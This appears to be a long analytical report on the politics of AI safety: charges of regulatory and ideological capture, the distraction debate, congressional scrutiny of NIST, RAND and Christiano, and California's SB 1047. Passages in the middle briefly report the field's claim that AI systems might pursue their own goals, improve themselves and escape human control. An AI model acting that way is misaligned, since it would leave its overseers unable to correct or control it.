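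However, researchers far more hostile to the industry have reached a similar conclusion. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) defines "corporate capture" as public bodies coming to act for companies instead of people. The researchers identified 27 patterns of capture and looked for them in 100 articles published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. Among the most common were companies breaking laws or interpreting them contentiously, and claims that regulation stifles innovation. The count depends on what the articles reported, so it doesn't measure how often each tactic occurs. But it fits what the experts told Wei and colleagues, that companies mainly want fewer rules.

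Congress never passed a licensing law. Executive Order 14110 required reports, not licences, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Raji's criticism was a good reason to design any licence carefully, but the capture she warned of did not happen.

### One funder and one doctrine

The charge of ideological capture concerns Open Philanthropy and the people it paid, regardless of what the companies wanted. Open Philanthropy was certainly dominant within the field. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put its grants for reducing extreme AI risks at $330 million by 2023. They argue that the importance of this money is hard to overstate, and that it let the foundation spread its strategic preferences and ideology in many ways.

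In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues give the most detailed account of the shared doctrine. They call the field an "epistemic community", a group with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They say that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A student who joins through a forum may later write forecasts and papers that persuade other students. As members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, the community continues to be heard in debates about AI.

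This is good evidence that the field has a common culture, but weaker evidence that the culture controls policy. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their study can't show whether researchers who work on bias or surveillance recruit and persuade people differently. An official who hears an argument in public and agrees with it has not been captured. After Alstott and others testified in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that he was already worried.

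The doctrine also left a lot undecided. Campos and Schiff mention the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", but they describe deep disagreements about whether OpenAI and Anthropic do more good than harm and whether to pause AI development. Some people in the field thought Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI had sped up dangerous progress. Others replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, so the grant had bought some influence over safety without doing much harm. Still, people who disagree about all this can agree that preventing catastrophe comes first, and the critics objected to that priority.

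Campos and Schiff report that AI ethics, the movement concerned with bias, transparency and inequality, had unusual success for a new area of technology policy, and that government documents on AI very commonly include long sections on ethics. If AI safety had taken control of the agenda, its rivals should have had more trouble getting into official policy. In late September 2023, groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League held their own briefing on Capitol Hill, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji said that this alliance had less money and coordination than the network around Open Philanthropy. She was probably right, but that does not mean the alliance was shut out of policymaking.

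Venkatesh Rao, a writer with many friends in the movement, has since made a more careful version of the charge. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) groups effective altruism with AI safety, longtermism and parts of the AI industry as the "EA formation". He thinks its aims are mostly good but its reasoning is "low-empiricism". He argues that its members readily put a number on their uncertainty within a model but are bad at doubting the model itself, including its assumptions about which futures matter and who gets to set priorities. This is a fair warning about a field that gets so little feedback on its central questions. The charge is hard to test as a claim about power, because Rao counts anyone shaped by these ideas, whether or not they belong to the movement.

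Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes the narrower complaint that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. It notes that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, recently hired Caroline Ellison, the convicted former head of FTX's sister firm, Alameda Research. The hire was an obvious risk to the movement's reputation. But mainly funding itself would make the movement insular, which is a different fault from controlling Congress.

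The charge of capture was therefore right about the concentration of funding. One foundation provided far too much of the field's money for its grantees to count as independent voices, but nobody has shown that it controlled what officials did.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that they called such talk "fearmongering". Suresh Venkatasubramanian made the more specific argument that Congress would deal with AI only once. Both arguments rely on the assumption that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other.

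*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this assumption on the public in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

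Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average ratings, compared with reading nothing. Capability is on a five-point scale and the other ratings on a ten-point scale.

| | February 2024: 3,000 people, US | May 2024: 3,000 people, US and UK | June 2024: 4,800 people, US |
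|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested (an adjusted P value of 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05), and it did not recur in the larger June study. The increases in perceived existential harm remained significant after the correction. In the June study, people in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

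This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that frightening headlines make people care less about bias or lost jobs. It is much less relevant to Venkatasubramanian's version, because a Senate committee has limited time for hearings, whereas someone answering a survey can rate every risk highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the finding for individuals but says that it leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

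At that level the evidence is thin, but it does not support the critics. Executive Order 14110, which RAND's researchers helped to draft, had sections on workers, civil rights and privacy as well as the reporting rules for large models. Congress would be a harder test, because a president can cover many subjects in an order without finding votes for each one.

Warnings about extinction may also be too weak to draw much attention away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mostly for advocacy organisations, argue that campaigns based on existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They say that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the AI safety field itself had good reason to talk about present harms.

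### The evidence in 2023 and since

Venkatasubramanian called the field's warnings "speculative science fiction" and asked what they were based on, how likely they were and how certain anyone could be. A 2023 Washington Post article called the risk "purely hypothetical". Members of the House Science Committee later made a related complaint about the quality of the field's research.

These questions were reasonable because the case for existential risk then relied mainly on arguments about systems that did not exist yet and on expert opinion. Hoes and Gilardi cite a well-known survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. The researchers had no past cases on which to base these beliefs. Campos and Schiff add that only a minority of staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future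 of Humanity Institute, two of the institutions that shaped these ideas, had a background in technical AI research.

But a lack of data is a poor reason to ignore the risk of extinction from AI, because nobody can wait to observe an extinction before acting. A 5% chance would justify a lot of precaution. Someone who accepts that figure thinks AI will probably not cause extinction, so they are not a doomer in the usual sense. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 said that reducing the risk should be a global priority, but did not say that extinction was likely.

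There is now more evidence on one part of the warning, that people could use advanced AI to do serious damage. *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?* (Torres, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that a wave of AI-powered attacks had "flooded the internet" within weeks. In one case that October, hackers who may have used AI agents switched refrigerators in French supermarkets to defrost, ruining millions of dollars' worth of food. Torres is a prominent critic of effective altruism but called the wave "potentially catastrophic".

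The attacks suggest that the AI safety field was right to expect serious misuse. Because people chose the targets, the attacks don't test the field's other main claim, that AI systems might pursue their own goals and escape human control. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) criticises two publications from that year that treat the destruction or obsolescence of humanity within a decade as almost certain. He traces both to an older three-step argument that AI rapidly improves itself, becomes far more capable than people, and turns out to have lethal goals. Near-certainty about the conclusion requires near-certainty about every step. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, all three would have a 34% chance, which is far from certain but still alarming.

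The charge of speculation was therefore mostly accurate in 2023 as a description of the evidence. It was much weaker as a reason for governments to do nothing, and later events have weakened it further. It remains a good objection to the claim that extinction is almost certain.

### Too friendly to the companies

By late 2026 other critics were making the opposite complaint, that effective altruists do too little to restrain AI companies. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published by AI Frontiers, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to these companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. He wants "humanists" to take the lead instead.

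People on the movement's own web forum had raised the problem too. *Opinionated take on EA and AI safety*, a student's post, called the movement "far too friendly toward AGI labs" and asked why it was on good terms with Anthropic, a company that was speeding up AI progress. Campos and Schiff describe the usual defence, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic take the risks more seriously than rivals such as Meta, and that if someone is going to build these systems anyway, it is better to have cautious people among the leaders.

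*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, another post on the forum, makes a stronger argument because it does not accuse anyone of bad faith. If safety organisations depend on wealth from Anthropic, they become less able to say that Anthropic needs restraining, even if the company is behaving well. This money is likely to go to groups that evaluate Anthropic's models or do research that improves its products, rather than to groups that want the company to stop, such as the campaign group PauseAI. The groups that receive it can then grow faster without anyone ordering it.

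This is still a prediction about incentives. A good test would compare organisations with similar views but different donors, to see whether those with Anthropic-linked money take softer positions on rules that would bind Anthropic. The amounts at stake have grown with Anthropic's valuation.

The complaint that the field promoted strict rules as a favour to OpenAI and Anthropic seems to conflict with the complaint that it is too fond of them to support strict rules. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested how both could be true. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and force their competitors to catch up. For example, a company that has already written a safety policy would spend little to comply with a rule that every developer must publish one, whereas a pause in training would be very expensive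 for it. People too close to the leading companies might sincerely support the publication rule and find reasons to oppose a pause.

The charge of ideological capture is also compatible with the complaint that the field is too friendly to AI companies, but only if the doctrine permits cooperation with them. Many people in the field think it does, while those who want a pause think it does not. The charges of distraction and speculation are closely linked, because time spent on a well-supported risk is not a distraction. The growth in AI-enabled attacks has therefore weakened both charges, at least where the field was warning about misuse.

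The complaint about friendliness matters most for the remedies for regulatory capture. To prevent capture, Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and funding that does not depend on industry. *Law Proofing the Future* explains that officials who know they lack expertise turn to the companies that have it. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that government offices need their own experts so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. Fellows paid by a foundation can meet this need as long as the foundation is independent of the companies, but Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic already made its independence doubtful in 2023.

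## Did the ties cost the field grants, appointments or access in Washington?

Few if any decisions in Washington clearly went against the AI safety field because of its ties to effective altruism, Open Philanthropy or AI companies. Between December 2023 and the end of 2024, opponents attacked a research award, an appointment and several organisations. The appointment went through, Congress allowed money for the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the organisations continued their work. Only the award, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had reportedly planned to give RAND, may have fallen through.

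Ties can do damage even when no one is refused a grant, an appointment or access. Decisions may come late, and an organisation under investigation has to use staff time and pay lawyers to respond. Officials may also avoid anyone connected with the field without ever explaining why.

| Date | Target | Main objection | What happened next | Cost to the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | NIST's planned research awards | No open competition, weak research | NIST said it had decided nothing; no award to RAND is known | Possibly a lost award or a delay |
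| March 2024 | Paul Christiano's appointment to AISI | Ties to effective altruism | He got the job in April | A few weeks' delay at most |
| July 2024 | Outside-funded staff at four agencies | Hidden influence on AI policy | No replies are known | Compliance cost, mostly to the agencies |
| September 2024 | RAND | Its work on Executive Order 14110 | No penalty is known | Compliance cost |
| November 2024 | Centre for the Governance of AI | Not registering as a foreign agent | The centre offered to cooperate; no enforcement is known | Probably a small compliance cost |

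### The House letter and the award to RAND

On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. They were Republicans Frank Lucas (the chairman), Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte, and Democrats Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee (Rep. Foushee's office, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, 2023). Because leaders from both parties signed, NIST could not treat the letter as a partisan attack on President Biden's policy.

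Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that NIST's handling of the funding had annoyed them. On 2 November, three days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, NIST staff told the committee's staff that the agency intended to fund AI safety research at two outside groups. NIST had given no public notice and had apparently held no competition. It then did not mention the plan at a public session about AISI on 17 November, or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December.

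The lawmakers also criticised the research, writing that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy", fail to give evidence for their claims and disagree about basic definitions. They wanted NIST to hold these groups to the same scientific standards as other recipients of federal research money.

They did not name RAND or effective altruism, but their footnotes cite the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and a RAND report on AI and biosecurity. The footnotes cite the RAND report as a worrying example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. RAND's spokeswoman, Erin Dick, replied that the committee had misrepresented it, according to an updated version of the story in Techno Artists News' *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023).

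Politico identified RAND as one of the two intended recipients, based on two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and an AI policy specialist at a large technology company. The committee's spokeswoman would neither confirm nor deny it. In February, VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* reported that the lawmakers themselves had expressed particular concern about a partnership with RAND, although their letter names RAND only as the publisher of the report.

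The letter's strongest complaint was about process, and it would have been just as strong if NIST had picked two universities with no connection to effective altruism. The complaint about evidence also had merit. The policy specialist told Politico that people worried about existential risk had "no benchmarks", which is a serious failing to an agency that specializes in measurement. Some experienced testers of AI models shared the committee's concerns, according to a WIRED story that AIPressRoom copied. But the government had set up AISI partly because good tests did not exist yet, so NIST could hardly limit its funding to people who already had them.

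The ties probably mattered behind the scenes. Both of Politico's sources said that RAND's link with Open Philanthropy and its growing interest in existential risk worried members and staff of the committee. The policy specialist added that people were asking how RAND was "still able to make inroads" while taking the foundation's money. This evidence is second-hand, and one of the sources worked in an industry with a stake in how NIST tested AI, but it is consistent with the choice of footnotes.

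NIST responded that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". On 19 December it publicly asked outside experts and companies for advice on testing AI models, though it is unclear whether the letter prompted this. An agency official again mentioned a competitive process in a January interview, Value the Markets' *Insider Q&A*. There is no clear public record that NIST made the award to RAND or formally dropped the idea.

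NIST later funded similar work, giving Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a joint centre to test and evaluate AI. HigherGov (2024), a database of government awards, dates the grant to October 2024 and lists it under NIST's standing programme of grants for measurement science. NIST therefore had an established way to pay for this kind of research, but nothing suggests that Carnegie Mellon received money originally meant for RAND.

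If RAND did lose an award, the objection that the process was uncompetitive is enough to explain it. The loss would have hurt RAND's standing more than its budget, since RAND already had plenty of money from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation.

### Money for the AI Safety Institute

Ten weeks after the letter, three of its signers, Representatives Stevens, Obernolte and Lofgren, asked the House Appropriations Committee for an additional $10 million for AISI (Rep. Stevens's office, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). They evidently wanted the institute to exist and objected to how NIST was choosing its researchers.

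Senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Maria Cantwell had made the same request in January (Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024)). All four had links to Horizon's fellows, through their own offices or, in Cantwell's case, through the Commerce Committee, which she chaired. Nobody has shown that the fellows had anything to do with the request. But if the publicity about Horizon had made AI safety embarrassing, these senators would have had the most reason to keep quiet, yet they signed a public letter.

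In March, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to set up the institute. Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025) explains that the law lets NIST spend up to $10 million a year on the institute, but that Congress cut the agency's overall budget by more than 10% for 2024 and kept it there for 2025. The institute would therefore have to compete with the rest of NIST for money from a reduced budget.

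The cut applied to all of NIST, so it is weak evidence that Congress was punishing anyone for ties to effective altruism. But it helps explain why NIST looked for outside help and why RAND was an obvious choice. In 2023, Good Ventures gave RAND more than two and a half times the most that NIST could spend on AISI in a year.

The Center for AI Safety also kept its place in Washington coalitions. In April 2024 it was one of five organisations that led an appeal to Congress to fund NIST's AI work in full, which more than 80 companies, universities and groups signed, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). BSA, the software industry's trade association, co-led the appeal even though FTX's bankruptcy estate had gone to court for the centre's records six months earlier and the House Science Committee had cited the centre's statement in December. In July, 50 groups asked the Senate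 Commerce Committee to give AISI a permanent basis in law, the Federation of American Scientists also reported. The House Science Committee itself later approved a bill for a federal AI centre whose work would include evaluating safety (Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*).

The field was also lobbying more. Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* reported that the Center for AI Safety and the separate Center for AI Policy registered their first lobbyists in late 2023. Each spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of that year.

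This is decent evidence that the ties did not shut the field out of Washington. But AISI was an easy case, because it tested models and wrote guidance, which much of the software industry was happy to support. That support is weak evidence of how the field would fare when it wanted something companies opposed.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano was the most exposed of the government's candidates to criticism over these ties. He had advised Open Philanthropy, accepted an FTX grant for his nonprofit, and led a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign if he joined AISI.

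VentureBeat's report relied on "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", both anonymous. It did not say whether they worked at NIST, how many people had threatened to leave, or whether anyone had done so in writing. There could have been two unhappy scientists or 20. Some discontent is quite plausible, but "revolt" overstated what the reporting supported.

The sources gave two reasons for the reported revolt. One was that Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity. The other was that the Commerce Department had rushed the hire without NIST staff knowing, reportedly on the orders of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Scientists might well resent having a senior colleague imposed on them whatever his philosophy, so even a real revolt would not have been purely about effective altruism.

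The only expert named in the article, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that the executive order required, and wrote on X that a quick hire should be celebrated. But he also understood why NIST's scientists would be apprehensive about evaluating "hypothetical risks", and hoped Raimondo would reconsider if the appointment drove the best of them away. VentureBeat did not mention that his employer had received grants from both FTX's Future Fund and Horizon, which would have been useful context.

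Raimondo went ahead and named Christiano head of AI safety on 16 April, along with four other senior staff, according to a copy of the announcement posted by Phib (2024), *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. No resignation in protest seems to have become public.

The press coverage continued after Christiano's appointment. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, which passed on a story from the technology site Ars Technica, described the staff opposition as "rumors" and VentureBeat's report as controversial. The headline was wrong to say he would run the institute, which already had a director, Elizabeth Kelly.

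Opponents therefore failed to stop the appointment they had the best material to attack. The ties may still have hurt other candidates. Raimondo was willing to accept bad press to appoint Christiano, but a less famous researcher with the same background might not have had a cabinet secretary's support. Nobody has compared how applicants with and without links to effective altruism fared, and the press doesn't report on candidates whom an agency quietly passes over.

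### Senator Cruz and the outside-funded staff

Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote on 1 July 2024 to the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation, the Federal Trade Commission and the Transportation Department about staff on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

In a letter to the National Science Foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz reasonably asked who had done the work that Biden's order required of agencies. The order had given them more than 100 tasks. In April the White House said they had met every deadline so far, but they had hired only 150 people into AI jobs. Cruz suggested that outside organisations had supplied and paid for some of the people who did the work, though he acknowledged that existing staff might equally have done it on top of their other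 duties. He couldn't check, because agencies do not have to report such assignments to the federal personnel office. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had criticised the personnel office in 2022 for not knowing how often agencies used them.

He demanded the title, office and duties of everyone working at the science foundation under the Act or similar programmes, along with a copy of each person's written agreement, by 15 July. The foundation had asked Congress for money to help support 1,630 such positions. If it had about that many people on loan at the time, it would have needed to find and copy more than 100 agreements a day, including weekends. Universities have lent it scientists for decades, so the great majority of those people probably had no connection with AI safety.

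Cruz also objected to former AI company employees working in government. His examples were Christiano and Tantum Collins, a National Security Council official who had spent five years at Google DeepMind. Both might see confidential data from competing AI companies. This was a better objection to Christiano than his interest in the long-term future, because it concerned a specific way his decisions could favour someone. Under federal conflict-of-interest law, a past job is not in itself a financial interest, but shares kept from it would be. Cruz did not say whether either man owned any.

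None of the four agencies' replies seems to be public, so the letters' effect is uncertain. The letters may have made some agencies wary of taking fellows paid by outside organisations, but Horizon's programme was still recruiting two years later.

### From "ties" to "charitable arm"

Cruz's letters also show how a charge can grow with repetition. In October 2023, a Politico investigation documented financial and personal ties between Open Philanthropy and AI companies. In March 2024, a New York Post headline described effective altruism as "secretly placing followers" at the heart of Biden's White House.

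Cruz cited both articles in July. He wrote that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of "his fellows" at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. In the next sentence he attributed the influence to large AI companies, which he accused of pursuing an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside the administration. The headline of the press release accompanying the letters, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (2024), also attributed the funding to "Big Tech", though it came from one donor's foundation.

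Cruz made the final version of the charge in a 13 September letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. This was wrong, because a company's charitable arm gives away the company's money, and Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy had also given money to OpenAI. Cruz's footnote cites Bordelon's article on lobbying, which opens with nonprofits funded by "tech billionaires" and offers little support for a claim about corporate ownership.

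He also told Matheny that "you are one of five members" of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, citing the company's September 2023 announcement. That was out of date, because Matheny had left the trust in December 2023 to avoid this kind of question.

Cruz made a stronger point only in passing. Although it was not illegal, Matheny helped oversee Horizon's fellowship programme as a board member while leading RAND, one of the organisations that hosted its fellows.

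Most of Cruz's letter argued that the Biden administration wanted to use AI regulation to censor conservatives, as he believed it had done on social media, and that RAND had helped with both. His evidence included Homeland Security contracts from 2021 and 2022, under which RAND studied misinformation. Effective altruism appears once, in a description of the former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley. Cruz drew useful details from the network, but he would probably have opposed the executive order without them.

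Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its part in the order and identify everyone who had advised the government on it. He also asked for the names of former government employees RAND had hired since the order, and of anyone at RAND whom another organisation had paid since January 2021. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024), a summary of his five requests, also lists a request for a list of meetings. Answering fully would have taken a lot of lawyers' time. Cruz was in the minority party and could not easily compel an answer, though he was about to become chairman. RAND does not appear to have published a reply or lost any federal work as a result.

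### Foreign agents

Cruz sent his last letter of the year to the Justice Department on 21 November, after Republicans had won the Senate. He argued that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank that began at Oxford, should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The Act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a foreign government, to disclose their activities and who pays for them.

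In the text the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz shows that the centre was foreign and tried to influence American policy. Most of its directors were not American, and its US branch had only a "virtual office". Its staff had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at the Senate's AI Insight Forum and lobbied in Washington. That week it was holding a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute.

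Cruz is much less convincing about whom the centre was working for. The law, as he quotes it, covers someone acting at a foreign principal's request, under its control or with its money. He pointed to the joint conference and to research collaborations with the British institute, but two organisations can run a conference together without one directing the other. He demanded that the centre itself register, though he might have argued that the American branch was an agent of its British parent.

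The centre told FedScoop that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required. The Justice Department did not immediately respond to FedScoop (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*), and no later action against the centre is known. Cruz released the letter in early December, after the conference, so it cannot have kept anyone away. Registration as a "foreign agent" would not have stopped the centre's work, though the label would have helped its opponents. The title of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) had already suggested a crime.

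In this letter, Cruz complained that the centre seemed to focus on "left-wing social policy", because it listed inequality and unemployment among the risks of AI. He did not mention effective altruism, Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz, and cutting every link with effective altruism would not have answered his complaint. A year earlier, critics on the left had accused the same network of ignoring inequality and bias, so groups in the field could not have avoided both complaints by changing the subjects they worked on.

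In April 2025 Cruz, now the committee's chairman, turned to a group outside the movement. He wrote to the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, about federal grants it had won for work connected to Biden's order. Simply having worked with AISI was now grounds for suspicion. The letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025) lists the forum's membership of AISI's consortium of outside organisations, and the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* describes the consortium's real aim as a regulatory framework for policing speech.

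By 2026 the worry about foreign influence had moved to China and to data centres. *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid to 'kneecap' American AI* (Nomani, 2026) reported that the Republican senator wanted the Justice Department to investigate a campaign against American AI infrastructure that he linked to Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai. On 21 July, six House members led by Lance Gooden made a similar request in a letter (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026). They relied heavily on the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), which blames the campaign on Chinese and Russian state media, nonprofits that Singham funds, and European billionaires who give to environmental groups.

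Gooden and his colleagues used the same law as Cruz and, like him, traced the money behind a policy argument and treated it as the explanation for the argument. But they named no organisation from the AI safety field. The Bitcoin Policy Institute comes closest to the field's subject when it complains about a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders held in April 2026, where two of the four speakers had ties to the Chinese government.

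The field could still come under review, because Gooden's group asked the department to check whether any organisation that lobbies on AI infrastructure or export controls should register. Many people in the field lobby on export controls. They mostly want the United States to keep advanced chips from China, the opposite of what the Chinese state media in the institute's report wanted.

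## What part did the ties play in the defeat of California's SB 1047?

In August 2024, both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Over the summer, opponents had attacked one of the bill's three sponsors for the group's links with effective altruism and its director's stake in an AI safety company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September without mentioning the sponsors. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a weaker bill sponsored by two of the same three groups.

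### What the bill required

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported that no existing model had reached that cost. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) summarises SB 1047's requirements. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against cyberattacks and a way to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. California's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in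 training, or 30% for repeat violations.

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsors are outside groups that help draft and promote it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, which lobbies on the centre's behalf; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, an economic policy campaign group. Only the first had prominent ties to effective altruism's donors.

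### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Pirate Wires (2024), a technology and politics publication, ran the most detailed attack on a sponsor on 19 July. Three days earlier, Gray Swan, which makes tools for testing and securing AI models, had launched publicly. Its founders included Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who had testified for the bill on 2 July.

Pirate Wires argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market he was helping to create. By its account, Wiener had contacted the centre about regulating AI, and the centre had then set up its Action Fund, which wrote the bill "in all but name". The bill would make developers test their models and hire auditors, and Gray Swan could sell them what they needed to comply. The article called the centre "closely associated with Effective Altruism" and put its grants from Open Philanthropy at about $10 million, but did not mention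 its money from FTX.

The account of who wrote the bill exaggerated the Action Fund's role. It relied on a podcast interview with Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, who had said the fund gave technical advice while Wiener and his staff "made the final call". Sponsors of California bills ordinarily give this kind of advice.

The charge that Hendrycks had a financial interest was stronger. He replied that the bill's audits would check whether a company had done what it claimed, not whether its testing was good enough, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. The Assembly committee's summary supports his description of the audits. But Pirate Wires answered that auditors would still need data from tools like Gray Swan's. A law that makes developers test for dangerous capabilities probably increases demand for testing tools, even if their maker does no audits. The bill would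 have covered very few developers, so the extra demand might have been small, but the director of a group sponsoring the bill should not have had any stake in it.

Six days after the article, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company also said it had no position on the bill and would never be a compliance auditor. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported SB 1047, valued the stake at about $20 million. If that is roughly right, giving it up is strong evidence that Hendrycks was not lobbying for the money. He would have done better to divest before he testified, because Fortune (2024) was still reporting the accusation that November, alongside the news that he had given up the stake.

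Selling the shares removed the conflict of interest but not the centre's link with effective altruism or its reputation for predicting doom, which Calvin had to deal with separately. He told KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, that nobody had to find "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible to support the bill. He cited the risk of hackers and foreign states using AI to take down critical infrastructure or design biological weapons.

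### What opponents put in writing

Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, campaigned hard against the bill. On 1 July Wiener complained to the firm and to the start-up investor Y Combinator about their letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). The firm's chief legal officer replied a month later in Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), whose 14 pages contain nothing about effective altruism, FTX, Hendrycks or any sponsor. He called Wiener's aim of protecting Californians "a laudable goal" but argued that the bill would fail to achieve it. The letter shows which arguments the firm thought would stand up to a reply, but not what the firm said elsewhere, since a lawyer writing to a senator is likely to be more polite than his colleagues are on a podcast.

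One of the firm's arguments was that the bill would burden start-ups. Wiener had pointed to the $100 million threshold, and the firm replied that several start-ups it funded had raised more than that. This was a fair point, but only about a few unusually rich start-ups. The firm also warned that three existing models exceeded another threshold in the bill, 3 × 10²⁵ operations. However, that threshold applied to the computing power used to fine-tune a covered model, meaning to adapt it with further training. The firm compared it with the total used to train the three models in the first place.

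On liability, the firm objected that executives would have to describe their models' risks under penalty of perjury, when nobody had agreed on how to measure them. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, objected more broadly that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse" in a joint letter asking Newsom for a veto. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members before their vote, argued for national rules instead.

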